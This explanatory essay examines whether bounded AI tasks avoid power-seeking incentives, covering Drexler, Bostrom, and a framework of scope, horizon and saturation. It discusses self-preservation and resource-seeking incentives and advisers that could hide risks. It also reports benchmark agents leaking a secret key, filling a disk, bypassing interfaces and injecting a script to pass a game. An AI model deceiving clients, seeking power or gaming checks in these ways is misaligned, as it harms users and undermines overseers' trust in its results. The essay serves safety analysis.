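# World-directedness of AI objectives as a matter of degree

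## The claim that bounded tasks keep AI services safe

An AI system's objective is whatever its choices have to score well on. A car's route planner ranks possible routes by arrival time, so arrival time is its objective. An objective is world-directed to the extent that it depends on the world beyond the system's own output. A translation program's success depends on a single sentence, a coding assistant's on a body of software, and a trading system's on a firm's profits. Writers on AI have long imagined machines whose success would depend on the state of the whole planet.

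World-directedness matters in AI safety because of an old worry that a very capable system with almost any goal might have reason to gather money, computers or influence, and to stop people from switching it off. A common reply is that systems with small, well-defined jobs would have no use for such things. Drexler (2019) develops this reply at length in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He expects advanced AI to arrive as a growing collection of services, including the service of developing new services, without the need for a single machine with plans of its own.

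### The basic terms

The specified objective is the score that designers use to train or direct a system. For a spam filter, it might be the share of messages that the filter sorts the way users sorted them. The learned objective is the aim that the trained system pursues, and training does not guarantee that it matches the score. Similarly, a school that rewards good marks can produce one pupil who cares about chemistry and another who cares about marks, and nobody can tell from the exam which is which.

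An AI service is a task that a system performs for a client, within limits of time and resources. For example, a traveller points a phone at a menu and reads it in English a second later. The client can also be another program. Drexler thinks an autonomous system that serves no outside client is better described as having goals than as providing a service.

An instrumental incentive is a reason to do something only because it helps meet the objective. A commuter who wants to catch the 7.40 train has an instrumental incentive to set an alarm, but no interest in alarms themselves.

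### Bostrom's two theses

Drexler built his case on two claims that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had used to explain why advanced AI might be dangerous. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named one of them the orthogonality thesis. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and "final goal" to mean something an agent wants for its own sake. The thesis is that the two vary independently, so a system of almost any ability could in principle have almost any final goal. For example, a highly intelligent machine could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allows some minor exceptions, such as a very simple system that may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal. He adds in a footnote that the thesis is about logical possibility and does not imply that giving a machine a chosen goal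 is easy in practice.

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that some subgoals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of circumstances, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, getting better technology and acquiring resources. Even an AI that only counts grains of sand would benefit from continuing to run and from having more sensors.

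Bostrom's case for self-preservation assumes an agent whose final goal extends some way into the future. Such an agent has a reason now to ensure that it continues to exist, because it could then act later to make success more likely. If the goal did not extend into the future, the agent would not have this reason. Bostrom also allows that an agent may do better with less knowledge or intelligence when acquiring more takes time, effort or storage.

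### Drexler's argument step by step

Drexler uses the orthogonality thesis to argue that instrumental convergence does not hold for every goal. If intelligence can serve any goal, it can serve goals for which grabbing resources would be pointless. The argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. More or less any level of intelligence can serve more or less any goal, and that includes the goal of completing a task of bounded scope and duration.
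2. The convergent subgoals, such as self-preservation and resource acquisition, pay off for goals that concern the future, and above all for goals of indefinite scope and duration.
3. For a task of bounded scope and duration, those subgoals bring no net benefit and waste effort.
4. Essentially all practical tasks are bounded in this way, or designers can make them so.
5. Therefore highly capable AI services need not seek power.

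Drexler's conclusion does not rule out somebody building a power-seeking system, on purpose or through carelessness. He thinks people will probably build the riskier sort of general-purpose agent unless others actively prevent it. But he denies that great capability by itself makes a system dangerous.

Drexler's example of wasted effort is Google's neural translation system, which has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given, however much intelligence one adds. A version that spent part of its time securing its power supply would return the sentence later and no better. He argues that developers usually weigh the quality of a result against the computing it takes, so any capacity that does not serve the task counts against a design. He compares this with engineering, where a race car cannot carry a load of passengers and a bus will never set a speed record. Strong optimisation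 that penalises computing use should remove off-task actions, along with the modelling and planning that a scheme to gain power would need. On this account, more optimisation makes a system narrower, contrary to what people in the field had often assumed.

Extra effort is wasteful only if it lowers the score. Suppose the objective measures only translation quality and doesn't penalize computing. Adding a machine that improves one word in a million sentences is then not wasteful. Drexler recalls Marvin Minsky's remark that the aim of playing the best possible game of chess could justify converting everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. So the premise about waste holds for bounded tasks whose objectives also penalize resource use. Drexler mostly has such tasks in mind, though the short form of the argument mentions only scope and duration.

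Developers know what they trained a translator to do, but the score they trained it on cannot by itself establish that it learned no other goal. Scott Alexander raised a similar doubt in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of the report. Developers might want a system that can reason across many domains, and might train it in simulated worlds, much as AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, improved by playing against itself. That process resembles the evolution that produced humans, and Alexander thought it might lead to agent-like drives, perhaps without the designers recognising them. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis does not settle whether this happens, because it concerns only what is logically possible.

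Drexler supports the claim that practical tasks are bounded with a sketch and a number of examples. Delivering a service and developing the system that delivers it are separate tasks, and both have to finish without undue cost or delay. So do the related tasks of asking users what they want, choosing and configuring systems, supplying resources, monitoring quality and issuing upgrades. He finds it hard to name a bounded human goal that some other arrangement would serve better. He divides even curing cancer, a favourite example of a dangerously broad instruction, into developing techniques, running experiments, modelling biological systems and treating patients, while people and public bodies allocate funding and oversee the results. No single system needs "cure cancer" as its objective. This shows that designers could divide a broad aim in that way, but how often they will want to depends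 on economics, since one system with the whole aim might be cheaper to run.

### What "bounded" has to mean

The claim depends heavily on the word "bounded", which Drexler uses for several things. He describes a service as delivering bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. When he explains why strong optimisation can reduce risk, he calls for objectives that are bounded in space, time and scope, and that also penalise resource use and effects outside the task. When he describes how developers set a task, the bounds apply to its purpose, scope of action, allocated resources and permitted side effects.

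Some of these limits apply to what counts as success. The scope of an objective is the set of things whose state affects how well a system meets it, and its horizon is how far into the future outcomes still count. Other limits apply to the means, such as a budget, a deadline or a list of permissions. A system can have strict limits on its means and still have an objective with a wide scope and a long horizon. Suppose a pension adviser program answers each client within a minute on a single computer, and its designers score it on the client's wealth at seventy. Its time and resources are as bounded as a translator's, but its horizon may be forty years, and its scope includes the client's later decisions and the stock market.

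The premise that convergent subgoals waste effort holds only if the limits apply to what counts as success. A deadline stops a system from carrying out a long plan, but the results of such a plan could still count towards its score. The premise fits a task-scoped objective, whose scope and horizon both end with the task's output. Drexler seems to mean this when he says that a high level of intelligence does not by itself draw a system towards convergent subgoals, even if people apply it to broad, long-term problems. A system can work on part of a forty-year problem with an objective that ends with its output on that part.

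If distant effects, such as damage to a neighbour's garden, don't change the score, a system with a task-scoped objective has no reason to cause them, but also no reason to avoid them. Drexler's text addresses this limit by adding a penalty for unintended effects that people would care about, so that stronger optimisation would work to reduce them.

### The cases in the middle

The argument needs a way to tell bounded objectives from world-directed ones. Without it, nobody can check whether the premise about wasted effort applies to a given service, or whether most of the practical tasks people care about are the harmless kind.

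Drexler's case is very clear for the least world-directed systems, such as a translator that takes in text and returns text. Knowing chemistry, history and a good deal about human motives would improve its translations without widening its task. Slate Star Codex wrote that a superintelligent Google Translate would not want to take over the world, or even to get better at translating. The most world-directed systems are also a clear case. Drexler contrasts bounded goals with explicitly world-optimising ones, and he expects enormous risks from autonomous corporations that apply a broad understanding of the world to unconstrained profit maximisation.

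Drexler is much less definite about tasks between these. He thinks it reasonable to expect that a wide range of tasks can follow the pattern of translation, but he calls the extent of that range "an open question". Two of his examples of tasks to which a machine could safely bring broad knowledge, driving a car and engineering a city's transport system, show why. A driving system has to steer among real people, but the trip ends. A transport designer delivers only a document, but a good plan moves people well for decades. The design task resembles a long translation if the plan is scored against a fixed list of requirements, but it is more like running a company if the score depends on the traffic ten years later. Profit maximisation also has a middle range. Drexler's warning is about the unconstrained kind, which differs from a pricing program with a fixed budget and one quarter to show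 results.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a London talk that shares its title with his later report, Drexler (2018) rejects using agency to separate safe AI systems from unsafe ones. An audience member asked at what point a service becomes an agent as its goals grow more general. He answered that "agent" has no sharp definition and described a spectrum from self-driving cars to systems with much greater powers of planning. His hardest case was military systems that execute tactics at machine speed and draw up strategic options for commanders. He would call many of these agents, but he still counts them as services because their tasks and goals are bounded. His distinction therefore depends on boundedness, not agency. Later in the same discussion, he explained a bounded goal as one that is "not about reshaping the world". This again identifies only the far end of the range and does not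 settle how to classify transport plans and pricing programs.

Drexler acknowledges that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe general-purpose agents. His topics for further study include the boundaries beyond which some combination of task and system design becomes dangerous.

How much this admission weakens Drexler's argument depends on what the argument is meant to show. Nobody can name the exact amount of salt that harms a person, but a pinch is still safe. Similarly, the case for the sentence translator holds however vague the boundary is for broader tasks. But Drexler's fourth premise covers essentially all practical tasks, and many of those that clients would pay most for, such as designing, managing, investing and planning, fall between a single sentence and the whole world in scope. We can conclude very little about these tasks from the clear case of translation.

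It remains unclear whether bounded and world-directed objectives differ in kind or in degree. If they differ in kind, an objective either has some distinguishing feature or lacks it, a designer can check for that feature, and Drexler's reasoning applies to every system whose objective is bounded. If they differ in degree, the incentive to take resources might grow slowly as scope and horizon widen, or it might jump at some point, and calling a task "bounded" would no longer show which side of the jump it is on.

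The other question, which arises only if the difference is one of degree, is whether the argument can still be made. It would need something to replace the missing line, such as an estimate of how strong the incentive is for a particular system, with a margin for error, or a safeguard that works wherever the system falls on the scale. Drexler hopes that arrangements in which many separate services make proposals and criticise and check one another's work can provide such a safeguard.

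## What makes one objective reach further into the world than another

"World-directed" covers four separate properties of an objective: scope, horizon, saturation (whether extra resources keep improving the score), and effect-dependence (whether the score comes from the output itself or from what the output causes). This is partly why transport plans and pricing programs are hard to place between a sentence translator and a machine that optimises the whole planet.

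Let o be a system's output, such as a translated sentence or a day's trades. Let w be the state of everything else, past, present and future, including the input the system received. The objective is then a function U(o, w) that scores each combination of output and world.

### Scope

A variable is within an objective's scope if changing it alone can change the score of a fixed output. Formally, x is in scope if U(o, w) ≠ U(o, w′) for some output o and some world states w and w′ that differ only in x.

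One program forecasts tomorrow's rainfall in Bergen, and another forecasts it for every city on Earth. If an extra centimetre of rain fell in Lagos and both forecasts stayed the same, the global program's score would change but the Bergen program's would not. Even a translator has a small scope on this definition, because the quality of an English translation depends on the French sentence it translates.

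Drexler's penalty for side effects widens an objective's scope, because the score now also depends on a neighbour's garden. How much this matters depends on the form of the penalty. A system that loses points only for damage it causes has a reason to stay away from the garden. If it loses points whenever the garden is in bad condition, it also has a reason to water the garden and keep other people out. Designers who want a narrow objective therefore need to penalise only the system's own effects.

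### Horizon

An objective's horizon is the latest time at which something in scope can still change the score. Suppose two programs advise the owner of the same woodland, one scored on the price of the timber sold this year and the other on the woodland's value in sixty years. A storm thirty years from now would greatly change the second program's score but not affect the first's.

Many objectives give gradually less weight to later outcomes instead of ending on a fixed date. Designers of reinforcement-learning systems, which learn from rewards, often multiply a reward's weight by a constant factor below 1 for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one, and a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1%. How far ahead such an objective reaches then depends on how small a weight one is willing to ignore.

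As with the pension adviser, an objective's horizon can be much longer than the time the system runs. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) points out that a system with a short run time might still reason about what happens after it stops, and might launch new copies that share its long-term goal. The paper compares this with people who pursue projects over centuries by delegating them to later generations. Conversely, a smoke detector may run for ten years, but its score at each moment depends only on whether there is smoke at that moment.

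Bostrom tied self-preservation to goals that extend into the future, and how far a goal extends also determines how long that incentive lasts. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", but as Ngo and colleagues note, survival helps a coffee-fetching robot only for as long as the errand takes.

### Saturation

Let V(r) be the best expected score a system can achieve with an amount r of resources, such as money, computing power or time. An objective saturates at the point where V stops rising as r grows.

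The task of deciding whether 1,000,003 is prime saturates almost immediately, because a laptop can settle it in a fraction of a second and a warehouse of computers would return the same answer. The task of finding the largest prime possible doesn't saturate, because each extra computer improves the chance of finding a larger one. Neither score depends on anything in the world beyond the question and the answer, so scope and horizon can't explain the difference.

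Some writers treat saturation as part of what makes a goal a task. *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, defines a task as a goal that a system can satisfy as fully as possible by optimising a bounded part of space, for a limited time, with limited effort. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* adds that the preference for a finished task should not keep rising as the system spends more effort on it.

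An objective with a narrow scope, a short horizon and a capped score can still reward endless effort. Arbital uses an example from Disney's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, in which Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broomstick scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by one o'clock and 0 otherwise. The scope is one cauldron, the horizon is one o'clock, and no outcome can score more than 1. But the broomstick's cameras or memory might be faulty, so it can never be completely sure that the cauldron is full. If it is 99.9% sure, its expected score is 0.999, and another bucket of water might raise this to 0.9995. Some further effort can always raise the expected score slightly, so a broomstick that maximises expected score keeps adding water and floods the workshop.

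Arbital suggests a different rule, under which the broomstick accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.95, carries it out and stops. Under this rule, the broomstick does seem to run out of uses for extra resources, although it could still accept a plan that reaches 0.95 by flooding the workshop. So whether a system keeps finding uses for more resources depends on both the score and how the system uses it.

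The phrase "bounded utility function" can hide the difference between scope and saturation. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome. In a 2019 online discussion of Drexler's report, one writer used the phrase for the kind of narrow objective Drexler had in mind. A reader pointed out that it usually describes a function's range and means that its values never go above some limit. The reader thought the writer was instead referring to the function's domain, the set of inputs it accepts. The writer agreed that he did not mean the range. He said "domain" was possibly right but less informative than he would like, since he meant the parts of space and time that matter to the system.

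His hesitation about "domain" was reasonable. Anyone can rewrite a function of one sentence as a function of the entire universe by adding variables that never change the result. The new function has an enormous domain but is no more world-directed than the original. Scope, as defined above, therefore depends on which variables change the score, not on which ones the function formally takes as inputs.

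The range of values an objective can take is independent of its scope, meaning how much of the world it depends on. The share of the world's people who have clean water can never exceed 1, but it can change when a well dries up anywhere. The size of the largest prime found has no upper limit, but it depends on a single number. An objective with a limited range also doesn't have to saturate. A score of r/(1 + r) always stays below 1, yet it rises with every additional unit of r.

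### Effect-dependence

Suppose one program predicts how moist the soil in a field will be tomorrow, and another opens and closes irrigation valves to keep the soil at a chosen moisture. Both have the same soil in scope and a horizon of one day. But the forecaster does well by matching its output to the soil, while the controller does well by changing the soil. Because the controller's output alters the world, its score in the notation above is U(o, w(o)), where w(o) is the world that results from the output o.

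*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) uses a diagram to check whether a system could have a control incentive on a variable, which is roughly a reason to influence that variable as a means to higher utility. The diagram has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly influences, and it marks the system's decision and its utility. A control incentive on a variable is possible exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to the utility. In the paper's school example, control incentives are possible for class attendance and test results but not for student illness. Whether a possible incentive actually exists depends on the specific probabilities and utilities.

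For the valve controller, arrows lead from the decision to the soil and from the soil to the score. For the forecaster, the soil also affects the score, but no arrow leads from the forecast to the soil, so the forecaster has no incentive to change the soil.

A forecast can start to influence what it predicts without any change to the scoring rule. If farmers water their fields when the forecast predicts dry soil, the forecast influences the soil. Ngo and colleagues mention predictive models that learn to make self-fulfilling prophecies, in which predicting an outcome makes it more likely. For example, a widely read prediction that a bank will fail can help bring down the bank. Whether an objective is effect-dependent therefore depends on its setting, and a designer cannot determine this from the scoring rule alone.

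### Broadly-scoped goals

Ngo and colleagues use one term, "broadly-scoped goals", to cover several of these properties. These are the goals that concern them most, and they apply to "long timeframes, large scales, wide ranges of tasks, or unprecedented situations". They are writing about learned objectives, and by a goal they mean a set of outcomes that a trained system consistently tries to bring about by predicting the results of its behaviour.

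Long timeframes correspond to a long horizon, and large scales mostly correspond to a wide scope. Ngo and colleagues illustrate both with the human desire for approval. People grow up seeking approval from those around them, but when they get the chance, they often seek it from people across the world or in later generations.

In an endnote, Ngo and colleagues also count a goal as broader if it still applies when the system could achieve it to an extreme extent, or when the system can influence it only with low probability. Both additions concern saturation, the point at which a system has no reason to do more. If a goal still applies at the extreme, a system that has already achieved a lot can still use more resources. If it still applies at low probabilities, a system that has almost certainly succeeded still has a reason to act, since acting might make success slightly more likely.

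"Wide ranges of tasks" and "unprecedented situations" describe when a goal is active, not what counts towards it, so they don't match any of the four quantities. Ngo and colleagues give the example of InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English and that also followed instructions in French. Its apparent goal of following instructions covers more situations than the training did, but each instruction might still ask for only one paragraph. Conversely, a program might pursue a goal about the whole planet's climate only when one particular user types one particular command.

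Because the definition joins its criteria with "or", a goal can count as broadly scoped by meeting only one of them. A thermostat's goal of keeping one room comfortable for the next fifty years would qualify because of its timeframe alone.

### Why some objectives cannot be ranked

Compare that thermostat with a trading agent that runs for one day. Suppose the thermostat's score is the number of hours over the next fifty years in which the room stays between 19 and 21 °C. Its horizon is fifty years, and its scope is one room and whatever else its designers put into the score. The score saturates early because fifty years contain only about 438,000 hours, and a good heater, some insulation and spare parts would keep the room in range for nearly all of them.

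Suppose the trading agent's score is its profit when the market closes. The objective's scope includes the prices of thousands of shares and bonds, and its horizon is a few hours. It saturates late, if at all, because more capital usually allows more profit, although large trades move prices against the trader and reduce the gain from each extra dollar.

Both objectives depend on effects, but the thermostat's has a longer horizon, while the trading agent's has a wider scope and a later saturation point. Their instrumental incentives also differ. The thermostat could benefit from a power supply that lasts for decades, but it has little use for a billion dollars. The trading agent could use that money immediately, though it gains nothing from running past the end of the day.

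The answer would change if the thermostat's score at each minute depended only on the temperature at that minute, with no weight on later minutes. It would still run for fifty years, but its horizon would be one minute, and the trading agent would then exceed it on scope, horizon and saturation.

One objective clearly reaches at least as far as another if its scope contains the other's scope, its horizon is at least as late, its saturation point is at least as high, and its score depends on at least as many effects of the output. This is a partial order, so some pairs can't be ranked, such as when one objective has a broader scope but an earlier horizon than the other.

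| Objective | Scope | Horizon | Saturation | Source of the score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decide whether one number is prime | The question | The answer | Almost immediate | The answer |
| Find the largest prime possible | The question | The answer | None | The answer |
| Forecast next month's rain in every city | Rain in every city | One month | Late | The match between forecast and rain |
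| Keep one room comfortable for fifty years | One room | Fifty years | Early | Effects on the room |
| Make the most trading profit today | Market prices and the firm's account | Close of trading | Late or none | Effects of the trades |
| Make as many paperclips as possible | Every paperclip anywhere | None | None | Effects on matter everywhere |

The paperclip objective, Arbital's example of something that is definitely not a task, reaches further than the thermostat's or the trading agent's objective in every column. But the forecaster can't be ranked against either the thermostat or the search for large primes.

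Even comparing objectives by scope alone doesn't always give a ranking. One objective might cover the buses of Oslo and another the water supply of Lima, and neither scope contains the other. Counting the variables in scope doesn't solve this, because the count depends on how one describes the world. For example, the temperature of a room is a single variable, but it summarises the motion of an enormous number of molecules.

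A single measure of world-directedness therefore needs weights that suit its purpose. Horizon should get the most weight if the worry is that a system will resist being switched off next year, but scope, saturation and effect-dependence should get more if it is what the system might do today.

### Capability, knowledge, autonomy and size of effect

An objective's reach is different from the capability of the system pursuing it, though the two are easy to confuse. Under Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, a highly capable system can have a very narrow goal. AlphaGo's goal was to win the game it was playing, and a stronger Go program would have the same goal. Capability can still increase effect-dependence, because a more capable system may find ways to influence things that its score already depends on.

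An objective's reach is also separate from what the system knows. Drexler's report for the Future of Humanity Institute describes a translator as a function from one string of text to another. Such a translator does better if it knows chemistry, but chemistry is still outside the scope of its objective, because no chemical fact outside the sentence changes how good the translation is.

Giving an AI agent more autonomy does not by itself widen its specified objective. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and argue that developers can choose it separately from capability. They describe five levels, in which the user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. In their example, an agent has the same model, tools and computer at every level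 and receives the same request, to help a user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. At the lowest level, the user plans the work and the agent suggests search queries. At the middle level, the agent plans and does most of the research, and consults the user about its direction. Feng and colleagues also describe a highly autonomous agent that runs continuously without supervision but can only use a calculator. Its objective could be as narrow as doing sums correctly.

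A narrow objective can have very large effects. A program that translates one clause of a peace treaty may change the course of a war, even though its score depends only on how well it translates the clause. An objective about the whole world may have no effect if the system pursuing it is weak and nobody reads its output.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate an agent's influence on the world with a scale called efficacy. It combines how much an agent can change its environment with whether that environment is simulated, physical or mediated, meaning that the agent affects the outside world only through people. An agent with limited powers in a physical environment gets the same rating, E.3, as one with intermediate powers in a mediated environment. They also point out that the same model can have very different efficacy depending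 on its tools and surroundings. Connecting a model to a bank account would raise its efficacy, but its objective might stay the same.

Researchers who evaluate AI agents mostly measure properties of this kind. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) sorts evaluation methods under five headings: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour (the ability to form, understand and achieve objectives) and temporal coherence (consistency across memory, context and intent). An agent could do well on all five even if its objective concerned only a single web page.

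### Complex goals with a narrow reach

Complexity is perhaps the easiest property to mistake for reach. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel introduce goal complexity with the examples of turning off a light switch, finding a life partner and setting the interest rate for a national economy. Each goal is more complex than the one before, but it also has a wider scope and a longer time horizon, so the examples don't separate complexity from reach.

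Their scale does separate them. It has six levels:

- GC.0: the system has no goal.
- GC.1: the agent can pursue a single goal fairly directly.
- GC.2: the agent can pursue a single goal that takes a more complex sequence of actions.
- GC.3: the agent can break a complex goal into subgoals and pursue them fairly directly.
- GC.4: the agent can handle many subgoals that it has to balance and put in order, some of them difficult in themselves.
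- GC.5: the agent can do all of this, and can also generate its own goals without limit and interpret underspecified objectives.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate Waymo's self-driving car GC.4 for goal complexity, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with access to software tools. The car has to plan a route, avoid obstacles, obey traffic rules and balance safety against speed and comfort. But its objective on a given trip mostly concerns one vehicle and the people and traffic near it, and it can end when the passenger gets out. They rate the car only G.2 for generality, the range of tasks an agent can do. They rate AlphaGo GC.2 and G.1, and its objective ends with the game.

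A simple goal can also be far-reaching. One measure of complexity that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention is the length of the shortest description of a goal and of the conditions for achieving it. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is much shorter than a full account of good driving. Limits often make a goal more complex by this measure, because a designer has to add words to say where and when the goal stops. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel likewise count a goal with a constraint, such as achieving one thing without letting another happen, as more complex than the same goal without it.

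They also suggest using the length of the plan a goal requires as a rough measure of its complexity, and comparing it with the effort people need for the same task. A long plan doesn't imply a long horizon. A coding agent might do work that would take a programmer a week, for an objective that ends when the program passes its tests. The pension adviser, by contrast, has a short plan with a long horizon.

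Complexity and reach become harder to separate at GC.5. If a homeowner tells an agent at this level to "improve the garden", it might weed one flower bed, or it might try to change the drainage of the whole street. The instruction does not specify the scope or the time horizon, so both depend on how the agent interprets it.

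## Objectives over an answer, a screen and a codebase

Unlike an instruction such as "improve the garden", a scoring procedure can't leave its scope open, because somebody has to decide what to measure and when to stop. Many AI services now answer questions, operate computers or write software. How far each one's objective reaches into the world depends on what the score measures, when scoring stops, what remains in the world afterwards, and whether the system could score better by affecting anything besides its output.

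### Text in, text out

Machine translation, which Drexler describes as a function from text to text, is the simplest case. Developers train such a system on pairs of sentences that mean the same thing in two languages, and they can score it by how closely its output matches a good translation. What a reader then does with the translation doesn't change the score. Apart from translating better, the system could raise its score only by altering the reference translation or the scoring program, and a system that can only return text has no obvious way to reach either.

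A translator doesn't need to carry anything over from one sentence to the next. Discussing how to stop question-answering systems from colluding, Drexler points out that developers would naturally run a fixed copy of a system, without memory, on many separate problems. Each run is then a single decision with no history, so a translator run this way couldn't begin a plan while translating one sentence and finish it while translating another.

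Drexler argues that an AI system's behaviour can be bounded even if its knowledge is not, since broad knowledge improves a translator without widening its task. Google trained its translation system on tens of millions of sentence pairs. A later version handled twelve language pairs with no more parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) than a version for one pair, and came reasonably close to the best single-pair results. Researchers found that this system encoded sentences with the same meaning in similar ways, whatever their language. Drexler also expects larger systems to contain modules that specialise in fields such as chemistry and history. These modules would not be sharply separated, since a module for chemistry textbooks would translate better if it could draw on one for mathematics.

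Drexler finds the limits of the translation task in its training data, scoring functions, resource constraints and measures of efficiency, and he notes that nobody had to write a formal definition of translation. Neither a lack of knowledge nor the form of the function keeps a translator's objective narrow. A pension adviser that reads a question and writes a reply also maps text to text. If scoring helps to set the translation task's limits, changing the scoring can remove them while the input and output stay the same.

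### Advice and its acceptance

Bostrom calls a system that answers questions an "oracle." Drexler argues that these systems also affect the world, because clients act on the answers, even though oracles can seem safer than systems that act in the world directly. He compares an adviser scored on the actual results of its advice with one scored on the results the advice would produce if the client followed it.

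Suppose a program recommends savings plans. Let v be the client's average savings at retirement if she follows the recommended plan, b her average savings if she ignores it, and p the probability that she follows it. The program's score is p × v + (1 − p) × b if it is scored on her average savings whether or not she follows the plan, and v if it is scored on her average savings given that she follows it.

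Now suppose she would retire with £60,000 without a plan, £100,000 with a cautious plan and £120,000 on average with an ambitious one.

| Recommendation | Chance she follows it | Score on results outright | Score given that she follows it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious plan, described honestly | 90% | £96,000 | £100,000 |
| Ambitious plan, described honestly | 50% | £90,000 | £120,000 |
| Ambitious plan, with its risks hidden | 95% | £117,000 | £120,000 |

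Hiding the risks adds £27,000 to the ambitious plan's outright score and nothing to its conditional score. This illustrates Drexler's point that the expected value of an outcome, given an action, doesn't depend on how probable the action is. He expects an adviser scored outright to at least distort its account of costs, benefits and risks. He also thinks the standard problems of AI agents, including convergent subgoals, would then return in full.

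The two advisers have the same scope, which includes the client's savings and the markets, and the same horizon, which is her retirement. They differ in effect-dependence. Under outright scoring, the advice can change the score by changing her decision, so the system has an incentive to influence that decision. Conditional scoring removes this path, but the score still depends on the plan's consequences, so a plan that enriched her by cheating her sister would still score well. Drexler acknowledges that conditioning doesn't prevent such harmful plans, and that avoiding them depends on the quality of the options and of their assessment.

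Conditional scoring is also harder to carry out than to define. Nobody observes how a plan would have turned out for a client who ignored it. A developer might instead average the results of the clients who did follow the advice, but an adviser could then raise its average by influencing who follows. For example, a fitness program scored on the health of the people who stick with it could raise its score by scaring off frail people. Drexler's reasoning holds if the score is an estimate of what the plan would do for this particular client, whether or not she accepts it. If a forecasting model supplies that estimate, the adviser can be scored as soon as the advice is written. Its horizon then shrinks from decades to moments, but its score is only as good as the forecast.

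Drexler suggests that advisers offer several options with different costs, benefits and risks, and leave the choice to the client. An option is worth including if no other option beats it on one count while matching it on the rest. He warns that competition could undermine this, because advice optimised for appeal will often be harmful, just as the news stories that attract the most attention are often false. If a company trains advisers on conditional results but keeps whichever version attracts the most customers, clients' choices affect which version survives, even though they are not part of the training score.

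### What a screen-based test measures

A computer-use agent operates a desktop by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests such agents on 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent files a travel expense claim. It has to read the guidelines, find receipts in an email account, match them with bank charges, recover the employee's details from an earlier claim and fill in an old web form. A new email can arrive partway through and change what the claim should contain.

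The agent gets up to 500 steps. A checking program then reads the final state of the websites and files and compares it with a list of checkpoints, averaging about 27 per task. The order of the agent's work doesn't matter. Most checkpoints concern concrete facts that ordinary code can verify, such as the contents of a file. A language model judges the looser ones, such as whether an email suits its context. These account for 11.53% of the total score and at most half of the score for any one task.

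A strict score counts only the tasks on which every checkpoint passes, while a partial score averages the credit earned on each task. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, charts the strict score. The best agent in the June 2026 paper, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, got a strict score of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8%.

Developers have since reported much higher scores. Steel.dev, which runs a leaderboard for the benchmark, lists a strict score of 41.7% and a partial score of 77.9% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and notes that the run used modified tasks and grading. OpenAI reports a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Steel.dev, Astra's run covered only an offline subset of the tasks. The developers reported these results under different conditions, so they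 don't support an exact ranking. They suggest that agents have improved quickly, but that even a leading agent made at least one mistake in more than half of its tasks.

Scoring stops when the agent finishes or runs out of steps, and almost nothing it does persists. Yuan and colleagues built 31 websites to stand in for services such as email, banking and team chat. They renamed most of them so that an agent wouldn't confuse them with the originals and, for example, go to the real Gmail after closing a tab. Each run starts from a prepared state, and the organisers can reset the sites afterwards. Agents could still search and browse the open web, so it was largely these design choices that kept the tasks separate from the outside world.

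### Where the screen stops being closed

Outside the test, an email reaches a person, a payment moves money, and a visa application goes to an official. An agent can undo a change to a draft but usually not the effects of sending it. One task in Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2.0* listing requires the agent to go to a booking page for the hotel Le Meurice, select the Deluxe Suite, and stop before the user enters personal information. Up to that point, the agent has only changed a web page. Completing the booking on a real site would commit the user's money and take a room that somebody else might have wanted.

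These lasting effects don't widen the objective by themselves. The checker gives the expense claim the same score whether or not anybody pays it. Suppose a developer instead scored the agent on whether the money reached the employee's account within a month. The agent would still click through the same forms, but its score would now depend on the decision of the accountant who approves claims, which would move it up the scale in the same way as the savings adviser. It could raise its score by exaggerating the purpose of a trip or by sending the accountant reminders until she gave in.

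The user can also fall within an objective's scope before the agent submits anything. In another task, the agent fills in a form for an American exchange visitor's visa and finds that the applicant's financial certificate shows $12,000, but the programme costs $18,000. A careful agent stops and requests a new certificate. In the test, a language model plays the user and answers only from a fixed set of facts, so the agent has little to gain by pressing it. A real applicant might respond to pressure by producing a false certificate. An agent scored only on a complete application would do just as well with that certificate, unless its checker could detect the forgery.

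Yuan and colleagues run eight checks, separate from the score, for side effects such as leaked passwords, damaged documents, full disks and users added to high-risk permission groups. One agent published a software repository but exposed a secret key in one of its files. Another saw that the computer had about 398 MB of disk space left, downloaded 372 MB of audio for a mixing task, and filled the disk. A task-scoped objective gives a system no reason to protect anything outside the task, so neither outcome is surprising.

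The audit also found agents doing tasks in ways an ordinary user would not. Yuan and colleagues examined 216 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. In about 14%, the agent read hidden application data, and in about 33% it bypassed the visible interface, for instance by forcing programs to close or changing system settings. GPT-5.5 reached a passing score in Chrome's dinosaur game by injecting a script that scanned the picture and pressed the keys.

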